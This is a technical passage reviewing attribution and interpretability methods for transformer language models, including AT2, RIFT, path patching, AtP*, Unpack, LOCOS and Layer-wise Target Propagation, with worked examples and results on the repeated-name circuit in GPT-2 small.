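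Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the cost by learning from removals in advance. Their method, AT2, returns to attention weights but does not average them over heads. In one of their examples, a model has to find the shortest field goal in a football report. One head attends to the distances of the kicker's three field goals, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient $\theta$:

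$$s_j = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\; a^{\ell h}_j$$

where $a^{\ell h}_j$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example prompts and removed a random half of the tokens from each, in 32 different ways. They then adjusted $\theta$ so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked the probability of the original answer. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of a single run.

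In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7B reasoning model, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method, and it did about as well as methods that need at least 32 removals for every new prompt. AT2's training removes many tokens at once, so a word with a duplicate can receive credit in the runs where the duplicate is missing.

AT2 predicts the effect of removing tokens without dividing it into content and routing. Its coefficients are the same for every prompt, so two tokens that get the same attention from every head get the same score, even if only one of them carries useful information. The coefficients don't reliably measure the importance of individual heads, because a head can have a high coefficient just by attending to the same tokens as the heads that affect the output.

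### RIFT

RIFT, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, uses the same network of routes as rollout but, instead of adding up all routes, it scores a token by its single best one. They treat the network as an electrical circuit in which each step has a resistance of one divided by its weight in $W_\ell$. The resistances along a route add up, and the score is the inverse of the lowest total:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{\min_{\text{routes}} \sum_\ell r_\ell}$$

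A step that stays at the same position adds between 1 and 2 to a route's total. A step to another position adds 2 divided by the attention weight, so 20 for a weight of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01. A single small attention weight can therefore make a route's total very large. The number of other routes makes no difference, which removes the advantage of early tokens.

On 576 held-out prompts, RIFT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing a token. RIFT beat rollout, attention flow and distance from the answer in all 27 comparisons, under a decision rule fixed in advance. In questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it ranked the answer word first among 12 candidates in 55 of 64 cases for one model and 60 of 64 for the other. None of the three baselines did so in more than 13 cases.

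Much of this success comes from distinguishing relevant words from filler. In the synthetic tasks, which supply 448 of the 576 prompts, a simple label for whether a word belongs to a relevant record correlates with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT does. The tests used contexts of at most 307 tokens and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and they did not include AttnLRP or AT2.

RIFT uses only the heads' attention weights. It doesn't take the target into account and, because it averages over heads, it can't identify which head attended to the word. Jin and colleagues tried to add content by weighting attention by the size of the value vectors, but this made little difference in the synthetic tasks and slightly lowered the correlation on Wikipedia text. This doesn't fully test the role of content, since a large value vector may have nothing to do with the answer. Still, in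 tasks that consist of finding and copying one word, attention weights alone seem to capture most of what matters.

For the token that holds the answer, the best route nearly always has a single jump, straight from that token to the answer position. In the synthetic tasks with Qwen3, the jump is at the same layer in 87% of prompts. The head responsible may be in that layer, but Jin and colleagues have not tested this by intervening there.

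### Long prompts

Most of these tests use short prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested token scores on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They hid a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. Because of this design, only the system prompt, the secret sentence and the question should get credit, and the test measures their share of the total. They scored only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

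They compared six methods. Two use gradients, and TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. TDD works with the model's predicted token distributions, and AtMan suppresses the attention to each token and records the effect. The last one is AT2. These are the shares for Mistral 7B:

| Share of credit on relevant text | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
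| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 9.2% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimization | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, all six methods assigned more than 90% of the credit to irrelevant text. In a map from AT2, much of that credit fell on common function words and punctuation.

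The decline occurs partly because the relevant text stays the same length while the prompt grows. AT2 gives that text 2.8 times the share it would get from an equal split at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000, so by this measure AT2 became more selective. Thousands of tiny scores on unrelated text can add up to 94% of the credit even if the relevant words rank highest. The audit therefore gives more reason to avoid reporting shares of credit than to avoid reporting ranks. It also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect. But extra text competes for attention, so removing some of it could change the probability of "Yin", and a method that reported this effect would score worse on the audit.

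The last row is the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose. It gives every token a bias $\alpha_j$, adds it to the match between query and key in all heads and layers, and searches for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p_\alpha(\text{answer}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j)$$

where $\sigma$ here is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The second term pushes every bias down, so a bias stays high only where extra attention supports the answer. The biases themselves are the scores. Token vectors and model weights stay as they are, so the method measures how much the answer depends on attention to a token. That makes it a routing score, although a token has to carry something useful for the attention to pay off.

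This method does better than the others at every length, but it still assigns about 85% of the credit to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. It also needs a separate search for each prompt, and its results vary between runs. Its rankings are more useful than those from the other methods when only a few tokens can be kept. In a question-answering test with Qwen3 14B, Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept only the top 5% of tokens. The model answered 51% of the questions correctly with this method's ranking, compared with 36% with AT2's.

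### What a token score supports

A high token score supports the claim that a word matters to the output if the target and reference are stated and the method has passed a test such as disruption on similar prompts. Whether the score also shows how the word matters depends on how the method treats attention. If frozen-attention LRP gives "not" a score near zero in a film review, we can conclude that little of the word's content reached the verdict through the attention pattern that the model used. The word may still have affected the verdict by determining which adjective a later head read. If removal gives "not" a high score, the word did matter, but the score alone doesn't show whether it supplied information or directed attention. With a caption such as "LRP, attention weights held constant", readers can tell which of these claims the map supports.

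## Scoring the attention heads and neurons

Like token scores, component scores differ in whether they count routing, and also in how much of a component's downstream effect they include. A head can affect the answer by writing directly to the last position, by writing something that a later head copies, or by changing where a later head attends. Direct logit attribution counts only what the head writes at the last position. Activation patching counts all three effects together, and path patching can separate them. Attribution patching is a fast estimate of activation patching.

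### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores each component by its direct contribution, $h \cdot u_w$ for a head and $m \cdot u_w$ for a neuron. We can also split a head's score by the positions it reads from:

$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V)\,W_O \cdot u_w$$

A direct-contribution score can leave out content as well as routing. Suppose an early head writes "Mary" into the residual stream in the middle of the prompt, and a later head copies it to the last position. Ferrando and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because the value and output matrices of the two heads multiply into one. A frozen-attention token score assigns importance to the tokens the early head read from, but the head's direct contribution is zero because it added nothing at the last position. A frozen-attention token map and a direct-contribution component map can therefore disagree even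 on a prompt where routing makes no difference.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching measures the total effect. If $f$ is the target, $x$ the prompt and $x'$ the altered prompt, the score of a component $n$ is

$$I(n) = f\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - f(x)$$

The first term is the target when the model runs on $x$ but with component $n$'s output taken from the run on $x'$. A component that supports the answer gets a negative score, because the swap lowers the target. Researchers also do the reverse, putting the component's output on $x$ into the run on $x'$ and measuring how much of the target this restores.

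Running the model once per component is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for the neurons of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each token position separately.

Activation patching also doesn't show how a component's effect reached the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure one route at a time. A route runs from a sender, which is a head, to a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the stream. The method takes four runs:

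1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and store all activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender at its altered output and every other head held at its original one. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run it on the original prompt with only this recorded value inserted at the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the target.

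The first two runs can be reused for every sender, so testing all heads of GPT-2 small against one receiver takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. If the receiver is a later head's query, the result is purely the sender's effect on that head's routing. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is close to the sender's direct contribution but not identical, because the neurons are recomputed in the third run. Path patching therefore counts an effect that passes from the sender through a neuron to the logit as direct.

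### Attribution patching and saturated attention

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\Big|_{x}$$

This method applies input × gradient to components, with the altered prompt as the reference. Scoring every component for a pair of prompts takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

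Attribution patching also shares input × gradient's weakness with saturated attention. The gradient at a saturated head's query is close to zero, yet swapping in the query from the altered prompt may completely change where the head attends. In that case, attribution patching gives a low score to a query or key that matters a great deal.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax. For a query at position $i$, they combine the query from the altered prompt with the original keys, which gives new attention weights $a'_{ij}$. They use the gradient only for what comes after the weights:

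$$\hat I(q_i) = \sum_j \big(a'_{ij} - a_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

In the toy example, removing the cue's influence from the reading head's query lowers the attention on A from 0.9 to 0.5 and the logit by 1.6. Attribution patching estimates a drop of only 0.79. The corrected version multiplies the attention change of −0.4 by A's value of 4 and gets −1.6, which is exact because everything after the attention weights is linear here. If the attention on A had started at 0.999, attribution patching would have estimated a change of −0.03 and the corrected version −2.0.

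Altering one key can change the attention weights at every later position, so the compute needed for the plain calculation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a version that grows with the square, and correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two ordinary runs. But the correction applies only to the scores of the queries and keys themselves. The score of an earlier head that writes into the query still comes from a gradient that passes back through the softmax, so in the toy example its estimate stays at 0.79.

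A neuron's activation function has flat regions too. Suppose a neuron's gate value is −10 on the original prompt and +3 on the altered one, and each unit of gate output adds one logit. Swapping the gate value adds 2.86 logits, but the gradient at −10 is almost zero, so the estimate is too. This error affects any separate score for the gate, but not the score of the neuron as a whole if we compute it after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do.

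A second type of error comes from effects that cancel. A neuron might raise the target by 3.0 directly and lower it by 2.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 7%, the estimated total is about zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time, repeat the estimate, and average the absolute values. With the later layer blocked, the estimate is 3.0, so the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. They call this correction GradDrop, and the combination of both corrections AtP\*.

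Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used each method to rank the components, then checked the components in that order with activation patching. A good method finds the important components after few checks. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets. On a pair of prompts that ask for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, most of the further improvement for attention came from the softmax correction. Many of the components it recovered were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights substantially. GradDrop recovered three important neurons that the gradient had hidden. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so a direct-contribution map would have badly exaggerated their importance. GradDrop helped less when the researchers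 averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair.

| Method | What it measures | Cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Direct contribution | One run for all components (needs no altered prompt) |
| Activation patching | Total effect | Two runs, plus one per component |
| Path patching | Effect along one route | Two runs, plus two per route |
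| Attribution patching | Estimate of the total effect | Two runs and one backward pass for all components |
| Softmax correction | Better estimate for queries and keys | Less than two further runs |
| GradDrop | Screening for cancelled effects | One further backward pass per layer |

### The repeated-name task

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names when one of them is repeated. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than for the repeated one, and it prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases. Their altered prompts have the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main groups act one after the other. (Head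 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both counts start at zero.)

At the second "John", **duplicate-token heads** (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Four induction heads, which usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, supply the same information by another route. To find out what these heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the next group of heads in the chain. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

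The S in **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) stands for the subject, here John. From the last position, these heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their values carry the position information from that token into the stream at the last position.

**Name movers** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) receive this information through their queries. It reduces their attention to "John", so they give 0.59 of their attention to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues also computed what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

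**Negative name movers** (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they read. Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

To measure how much each group matters, they kept only the circuit, replaced all other heads with their average outputs, and then did the same to one group at a time:

| Heads replaced by their average | Logit difference that remains |
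|---|---|
| None (circuit intact) | 3.10 |
| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Three name movers | 2.11 |
| Two negative name movers | 4.07 |

The paper's list of replacements implies 2.62 for the intact circuit, so small differences in this table mean little. The name movers seem less important than the S-inhibition heads only because other heads perform their function when the name movers are removed.

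Ranking the heads by direct contribution gives a very different order. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head to the final stream, only the three name movers and two negative name movers, all late heads, had large effects. The four S-inhibition heads stood out only when the patched paths led to the name movers' queries. Patching the paths from all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

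In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which John and Mary had swapped roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the position information lowered the difference to −0.99, and reversing only the identity of the repeated name lowered it to 1.77. The full swap changed the difference by 6.71, nearly twice its original value, because the swapped outputs contain wrong information. Average outputs don't contain this wrong information, so the logit difference in the table fell to 0.24 without reversing.

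The S-inhibition heads therefore correspond to the earlier head in the toy example, and the name movers correspond to the reading head. The real chain has one more step, in which the duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads through values, which is a content effect. The S-inhibition heads then affect the name movers through queries, which is a routing effect. A scoring method that freezes the name movers' attention removes the credit for this whole chain, including the parts that only pass on content.

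Neurons also matter for this task, but replacing them one layer at a time hardly shows it. In GPT-2 small, the model can still do the task when any one layer of neurons after the first is replaced, but replacing all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

### Token credit for the repeated name

Given this circuit, the second "John" should have two opposing effects on the logit of "John". Heads can copy the name, which raises the logit, but the name also triggers the suppression that lowers it. The suppression works through routing, so a token score should fully reflect the suppression only if it counts the token's effect on routing.

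Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested this with a method called Unpack. Like frozen attention, Unpack takes the attention weights from a single run and doesn't recompute them, but it still passes credit to the components that produced them. It starts from the direct contributions and works backwards. At each head, it first divides the credit among the positions the head reads from, in proportion to what each supplied. It then splits each position's share equally among the components that built the value, the key and the query. Routing, which depends on the key and query, therefore gets two thirds of the credit at every head. A neuron in these models has no separate gate, so all its credit goes to the components that built its input.

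In the toy example, the reading head's 3.6 logits all go to the position of A, because B's value adds nothing. Token A receives 1.2 for its value and 1.2 for its key, and the remaining 1.2 goes to whatever built the query. If only the earlier head built it, Unpack divides that head's 1.2 by the same rule, which gives the cue 0.8 and the last token 0.4. The split into equal thirds is a convention and does not measure how much the routing changed the answer, so the cue would get the same two ninths of the credit if it had raised the attention on A only from 0.5 to 0.6.

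Dividing each contribution by the sum of all contributions inflates the shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Unpack therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. With contributions of 3 and −2, the shares are 0.75 and −0.5 instead of 3 and −2. Without this limit, Unpack's rankings were no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues scored the tokens for the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary". They compared the second "John" with a new name in the same position in matched prompts without a repeated name. The new name's credit towards itself shows what copying is worth when nothing suppresses it. Its credit towards an unrelated name shows what the position alone is worth. If these are $c_{\text{self}}$ and $c_{\text{other}}$, and $c_2$ is the credit of the second "John" towards "John", the results correspond to the index

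$$E = \frac{c_{\text{self}} - c_2}{c_{\text{self}} - c_{\text{other}}}$$

It is 0 if the credit for copying survives the repetition and 1 if nothing remains beyond the credit for the position. These are the results for GPT-2 small, as percentages of the total positive credit:

| Method | First "John" | Second "John" | New name, towards itself | New name, towards another | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
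| LRP, frozen attention | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.9 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 43.7 | 2.1 | 54.5 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| Unpack | 22.2 | 7.3 | 23.9 | 8.7 | 1.09 |

With frozen attention, the second "John" still looks like a moderately strong reason to predict "John". With Unpack, it gets slightly less credit than an unrelated name would get in the same position. Suppression has cancelled the benefit of copying, which is consistent with the component results.

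Frozen attention accounts for two thirds of the drop even though it gives no credit to routing. This is probably because the name movers attend little to "John" in these prompts, so the recorded weights already include the result of the suppression. However, frozen attention can't credit the second "John" with causing the suppression. Unpack's raw score of 7.3 is positive, so the suppression is visible only in the comparison with the matched prompts.

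The three methods differ in more than how they treat routing, and Chen and colleagues note that E has no known correct value to compare them with. Standard removal tests do not show which method is right. On ordinary text, a fourth method called Information Flow Routes did almost exactly as well as Unpack when tokens were zeroed in order of relevance. But its scores don't depend on the target, so it gives the new name 7.2% whether the target is that name or another one, and E is undefined.

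Unpack can start from any head and rank the earlier heads that feed its queries, keys or values. For the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads appeared in every ranking, with a median rank of 1, but for the keys they appeared in only 48% of rankings, with a median rank of 10. Unpack therefore found the same route as path patching, without an altered prompt. Its token and component scores had to agree with each other, because a token's credit is the sum over all paths that end at that token. The agreement with path patching is better evidence, since Wang and colleagues established the circuit by intervention.

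These rankings leave out layer 0, where heads get a lot of credit on any prompt. On the matched prompts without a repeated name, duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the S-inhibition heads' credit falls from 4.39% to 0.21%, but the share of head 0.1, another duplicate-token head, rises from 10.8% to 14.7%. A high score in layer 0 is therefore poor evidence that a head does anything specific to the task.

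Chen and colleagues repeated the token comparison on five Pythia models:

| Model size | First "John" | Second "John" | New name, towards another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 26.2 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 410M | 48.8 | −18.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.4B | 41.3 | −39.6 | 4.4 |
| 2.8B | 35.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 6.9B | 33.9 | −29.3 | 4.1 |

The second "John" always gets much less credit than the first, even though they are the same word, and always less than an unrelated name in the same position. Its credit is clearly negative in three of the models. The gap between the second "John" and an unrelated name is smallest in the 2.8B model, at less than 2 points.

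These results are evidence that token and component scores can agree. In GPT-2 small, both show the second "John" to be a source of suppression once the token score includes routing. For the Pythia models, the evidence covers only half of the comparison, because nobody has traced their circuits for this task by path patching in the same detail. Chen and colleagues tested a more general component score on these models, which measures how strongly a component affects where later heads attend. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this score and the damage from hiding the component from later attention layers was 0.72 to 0.86.

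### Where a head looks and what it writes

A component score can also go wrong by measuring only where a head attends and ignoring what it writes. Researchers who study long prompts look for retrieval heads, which fetch information from the relevant passage. The usual detector counts a head as a retrieval head when its most-attended token lies in that passage and is also the token the model produces. This works when the model copies a word, but not when it has to infer the answer. For example, the detector would miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and pushes the model's output towards "Yuki", the name of a person the passage connects with the tower.

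LOCOS, the method in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), scores heads by their output, using the direct contribution split by position, $\phi_{ij}$. It adds up the contributions from the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere. In the paper's illustration, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 logits and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. The subtraction filters out heads that raise the answer's logit whichever tokens they attend to.

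They tested the rankings on questions whose answers require inference, disabling the top heads and scoring the model's answers against the correct ones from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact, 0.292 with 50 heads from the usual detector disabled, and 0.000 with the top 50 LOCOS heads disabled. Disabling random heads made little difference, and disabling the LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of memorised facts close to normal. Disabling them also caused the steepest decline in the other five models.

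Unlike the usual detector, LOCOS looks at what a head writes and compares the passage with the rest of the prompt, so its advantage doesn't yet show that content ranks heads better than attention does. Gema and colleagues therefore built a control that makes the same comparison with attention weights alone. With 50 heads disabled, LOCOS was clearly better on Qwen3-8B (0.000 against 0.148, where lower is better) and Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346). The two rankings were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking was better at 20 heads (0.118 against 0.369). Much of the advantage over the usual detector therefore comes from the comparison, and including content mainly makes the results more consistent across models.

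The way they disabled the heads also limits what the test can show. They replaced each head's query with its average and left the values and outputs alone, so the head still produced output but no longer selected where to attend based on the text. They had chosen the heads for their direct contribution, but the test disrupted their routing. The collapse shows that these heads need to attend to the right positions, but it doesn't measure how much of their importance is due to content.

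Results on other tasks were mixed. Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts. For the Gemma and OLMo models, disabling the heads chosen by the usual detector lowered accuracy on MuSiQue more than disabling the LOCOS heads did.

Gema and colleagues also compared LOCOS with activation patching of single heads. Both methods ranked mostly late-layer heads highest, but their top-10 lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. In the Gemma model, LOCOS also picked several layer-0 heads that activation patching did not. Later components may cancel the output of these heads, or other heads may make up for the loss of any single one. Disabling only the layer-0 heads as a group would help distinguish these explanations.

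## Varying the weight on content and routing: where each score peaks

Each method so far divides credit between content and routing by a fixed rule. Frozen attention gives routing no credit, AttnLRP halves the credit wherever two factors multiply, and Unpack gives routing two thirds of the credit at every head. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, makes the split adjustable. We can score one model's tokens and components with the same rules, change only the weight on content, and see which weight ranks each best. If tokens and components do best at different weights, some of the disagreement between their maps probably comes from the split between content and routing.

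The content weight $p$ runs from 0 (only routing) to 1 (only content). Jantsch and colleagues write that component rankings are best at smaller "scales", meaning smaller values of $p$, not smaller models. The method first circulated in March 2026 as *Dual Path Attribution*, and its public code still has that name.

### The backward pass

LTP runs the model once and stores the intermediate values, then carries a vector back from the output to the input. The vector starts as $u_w$, the answer's column of the unembedding. At each layer, LTP revises the vector to include how that layer's neurons and heads would respond to the stream. Jantsch and colleagues call the result the effective target, which estimates how much each direction in the stream at that depth affects the answer's logit.

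Suppose a direction has no direct effect on the logit, but a neuron in the last layer turns each unit of it into 0.5 logits. Below that neuron, the effective target has a value of 0.5 along this direction. Any earlier component that writes 4 units along it gets 2 logits of credit, and LTP computes this without following the component's output forwards.

If $t$ is the effective target above a layer, the target below it takes two steps:

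$$t_{\text{mid}} = t + \sum_{\text{neurons}} g_n(t), \qquad t_{\text{below}} = t_{\text{mid}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} g_h(t_{\text{mid}})$$

The first term in each step accounts for the information that the residual stream carries past the neurons and heads unchanged. Its weight is 1 whatever $p$ is. The functions $g_n$ and $g_h$ carry the target back through individual neurons and heads, and $p$ appears only inside them. At the start, only the last position has a nonzero effective target. Earlier positions get theirs from the heads that read them.

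A token's score is its embedding multiplied by the effective target at its position, taken below the first layer. A component's score is its output multiplied by the effective target at the point where it joins the stream. The component's score is therefore its full direct contribution plus an estimate of what later components do with its output. No components come after the last layer's neurons, so their scores equal their direct contributions at any value of $p$.

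LTP scores all tokens and components in one backward pass and needs no altered prompt. Jantsch and colleagues timed it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On SQuAD v2.0, a set of questions about short paragraphs, LTP took 129 seconds, while activation patching and DePass each took about an hour and a half. On the much shorter prompts of Known 1000, LTP took 5 seconds and the other two took 15. All three used about the same amount of memory. Each additional value of $p$ requires only one more backward pass, so a sweep over many values takes little compute.

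### The rules for neurons

A gated neuron reads the stream twice, through its gate and through its up projection, so there are two paths back. Let $s$ be the gate's input, $\alpha$ its value after SiLU, and $v$ the up value. If $\lambda = w_D \cdot t$ is what one unit of the neuron's output is worth to the effective target, the neuron contributes $\alpha v \lambda$. The rules for the two paths are

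$$g_{\text{up}} = \alpha\,\lambda\,w_U, \qquad g_{\text{gate}} = \frac{\alpha}{s}\,v\,\lambda\,w_G$$

The up path treats the gate as a constant, and the gate path treats the up value as a constant. (Both also treat the factor that rescales the stream as a constant.)

SiLU is not linear, so the gate path needs a slope. LTP uses the ratio $\alpha/s$, which is the slope of a straight line from zero to the current point. For $s = 2$, SiLU gives 1.76 and the ratio is 0.88, while the slope of the curve at that point is 1.09. The advantage of the ratio is that multiplying it by $s$ gives back exactly $\alpha$. Each path on its own therefore returns the neuron's whole contribution, and LTP mixes them:

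$$g_n = p\,g_{\text{up}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{gate}}$$

With $s = 2$, $v = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the neuron contributes 2.64 logits. At $p = 0.2$, 0.53 logits go back through the up projection and 2.11 through the gate. The sum is 2.64 for every value of $p$, so $p$ is the content share of a neuron's credit.

The gate formula above follows the derivation in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text leaves out $v$, so the gate path would return $\alpha\lambda$ instead of $\alpha v\lambda$, and every neuron with a negative up value would pass credit back with the wrong sign. Reimplementations should use the appendix version.

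### The rules for attention heads

A head has three paths back. The value path treats the attention weights as constants, as frozen attention does:

$$g_{V,j} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, W_V W_O\, t_i$$

Position $j$ receives credit from every position $i$ that reads it, in proportion to the attention weight.

The query and key paths start from the effect of a slightly better match between query $i$ and key $j$. This is the rate from the first section, $\delta_{ij} = a_{ij}(v_j - \bar v_i)$, except that $v_j$ now stands for what the value at position $j$ is worth to the effective target at position $i$. A match is the product of a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is their length. LTP credits each factor while holding the other constant:

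$$g_{Q,i} = W_Q \sum_{j \le i} \delta_{ij}\,\frac{k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad g_{K,j} = W_K \sum_{i \ge j} \delta_{ij}\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt d}$$

Llama-style models rotate queries and keys by position, and LTP reverses the rotation on the way back. The query path stays at the reading position and leads to whatever determined the head's query. The key path leads to the position being read, so it credits a token for attracting attention.

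LTP gives the value path a weight of $p$ and the query and key paths $(1-p)/2$ each. Unlike the two paths of a neuron, these three don't return equal amounts. In the toy example, the value path returns the reading head's full 3.6 logits. The query and key paths return only 0.79 each, because LTP takes the slope of the softmax at the end point, as AttnLRP does. The head's credit therefore splits as follows:

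| Content weight $p$ | Credit to content | Credit to routing | Routing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.88 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 100% |

In a head, then, content's share of the credit can differ from $p$, which only weights the paths. Here content and routing get about equal credit at $p = 0.2$, and content still gets more than four fifths at a "balanced" setting of 0.5. If the head were saturated, with 0.999 of its attention on A, the routing paths would return only 0.03 logits, and routing would get about 3% of the credit even at $p = 0.2$.

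The total also falls below 3.6 in every row but the first, so LTP's token scores do not add up to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues accept this because they consider the softmax rule more stable than the alternatives. At the default $p = 0.5$, LTP assigns the same amounts to content and routing as AttnLRP does in this example. LTP at this setting therefore closely resembles AttnLRP, and for our purposes it mainly adds the ability to move away from the equal split.

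### Rankings at the default weight

Jantsch and colleagues use $p = 0.5$ for their main comparisons. They subtract disruption from recovery to get one total, so a higher total is better. On SQuAD and IMDb, they remove tokens only from the paragraph or the review and leave the rest of the prompt alone. These are the totals for token rankings in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Token ranking | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
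|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Input × gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP, $p = 0.5$ | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP has the highest total on all three sets, although plain attention weights do slightly better on disruption for Known 1000 and SQuAD. On SQuAD, where the answer appears in the paragraph, average attention comes within 2.4 points of LTP, so knowing which words the last position attends to is nearly enough. It isn't enough for film reviews, where LTP's total is more than twice that of any other method in the table.

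The results come from single runs, so a gap of 2.4 points may not mean much. The comparison also leaves out AttnLRP, the method LTP most resembles, so we can't tell whether LTP improves on it. LTP often leads in other models too, but DePass did better on Known 1000 in Qwen3-4B (20.5 against 15.8), and average attention did better on IMDb in Llama-2-7B (31.9 against 26.3).

For components, Jantsch and colleagues ranked all heads and neurons together, on Known 1000 and on the repeated-name task:

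| Component ranking | Known 1000 | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Size of the heads' activations | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Information Flow Routes | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| LTP, $p = 0.5$ | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Almost all of these differences come from recovery. Removing the top-ranked components destroys the answer so quickly that every method in the table except the random ranking has a disruption score below 1. The component totals therefore measure how well a model works with only its top-ranked components. Totals above 100 are possible because a good ranking puts the components that suppress the answer last.

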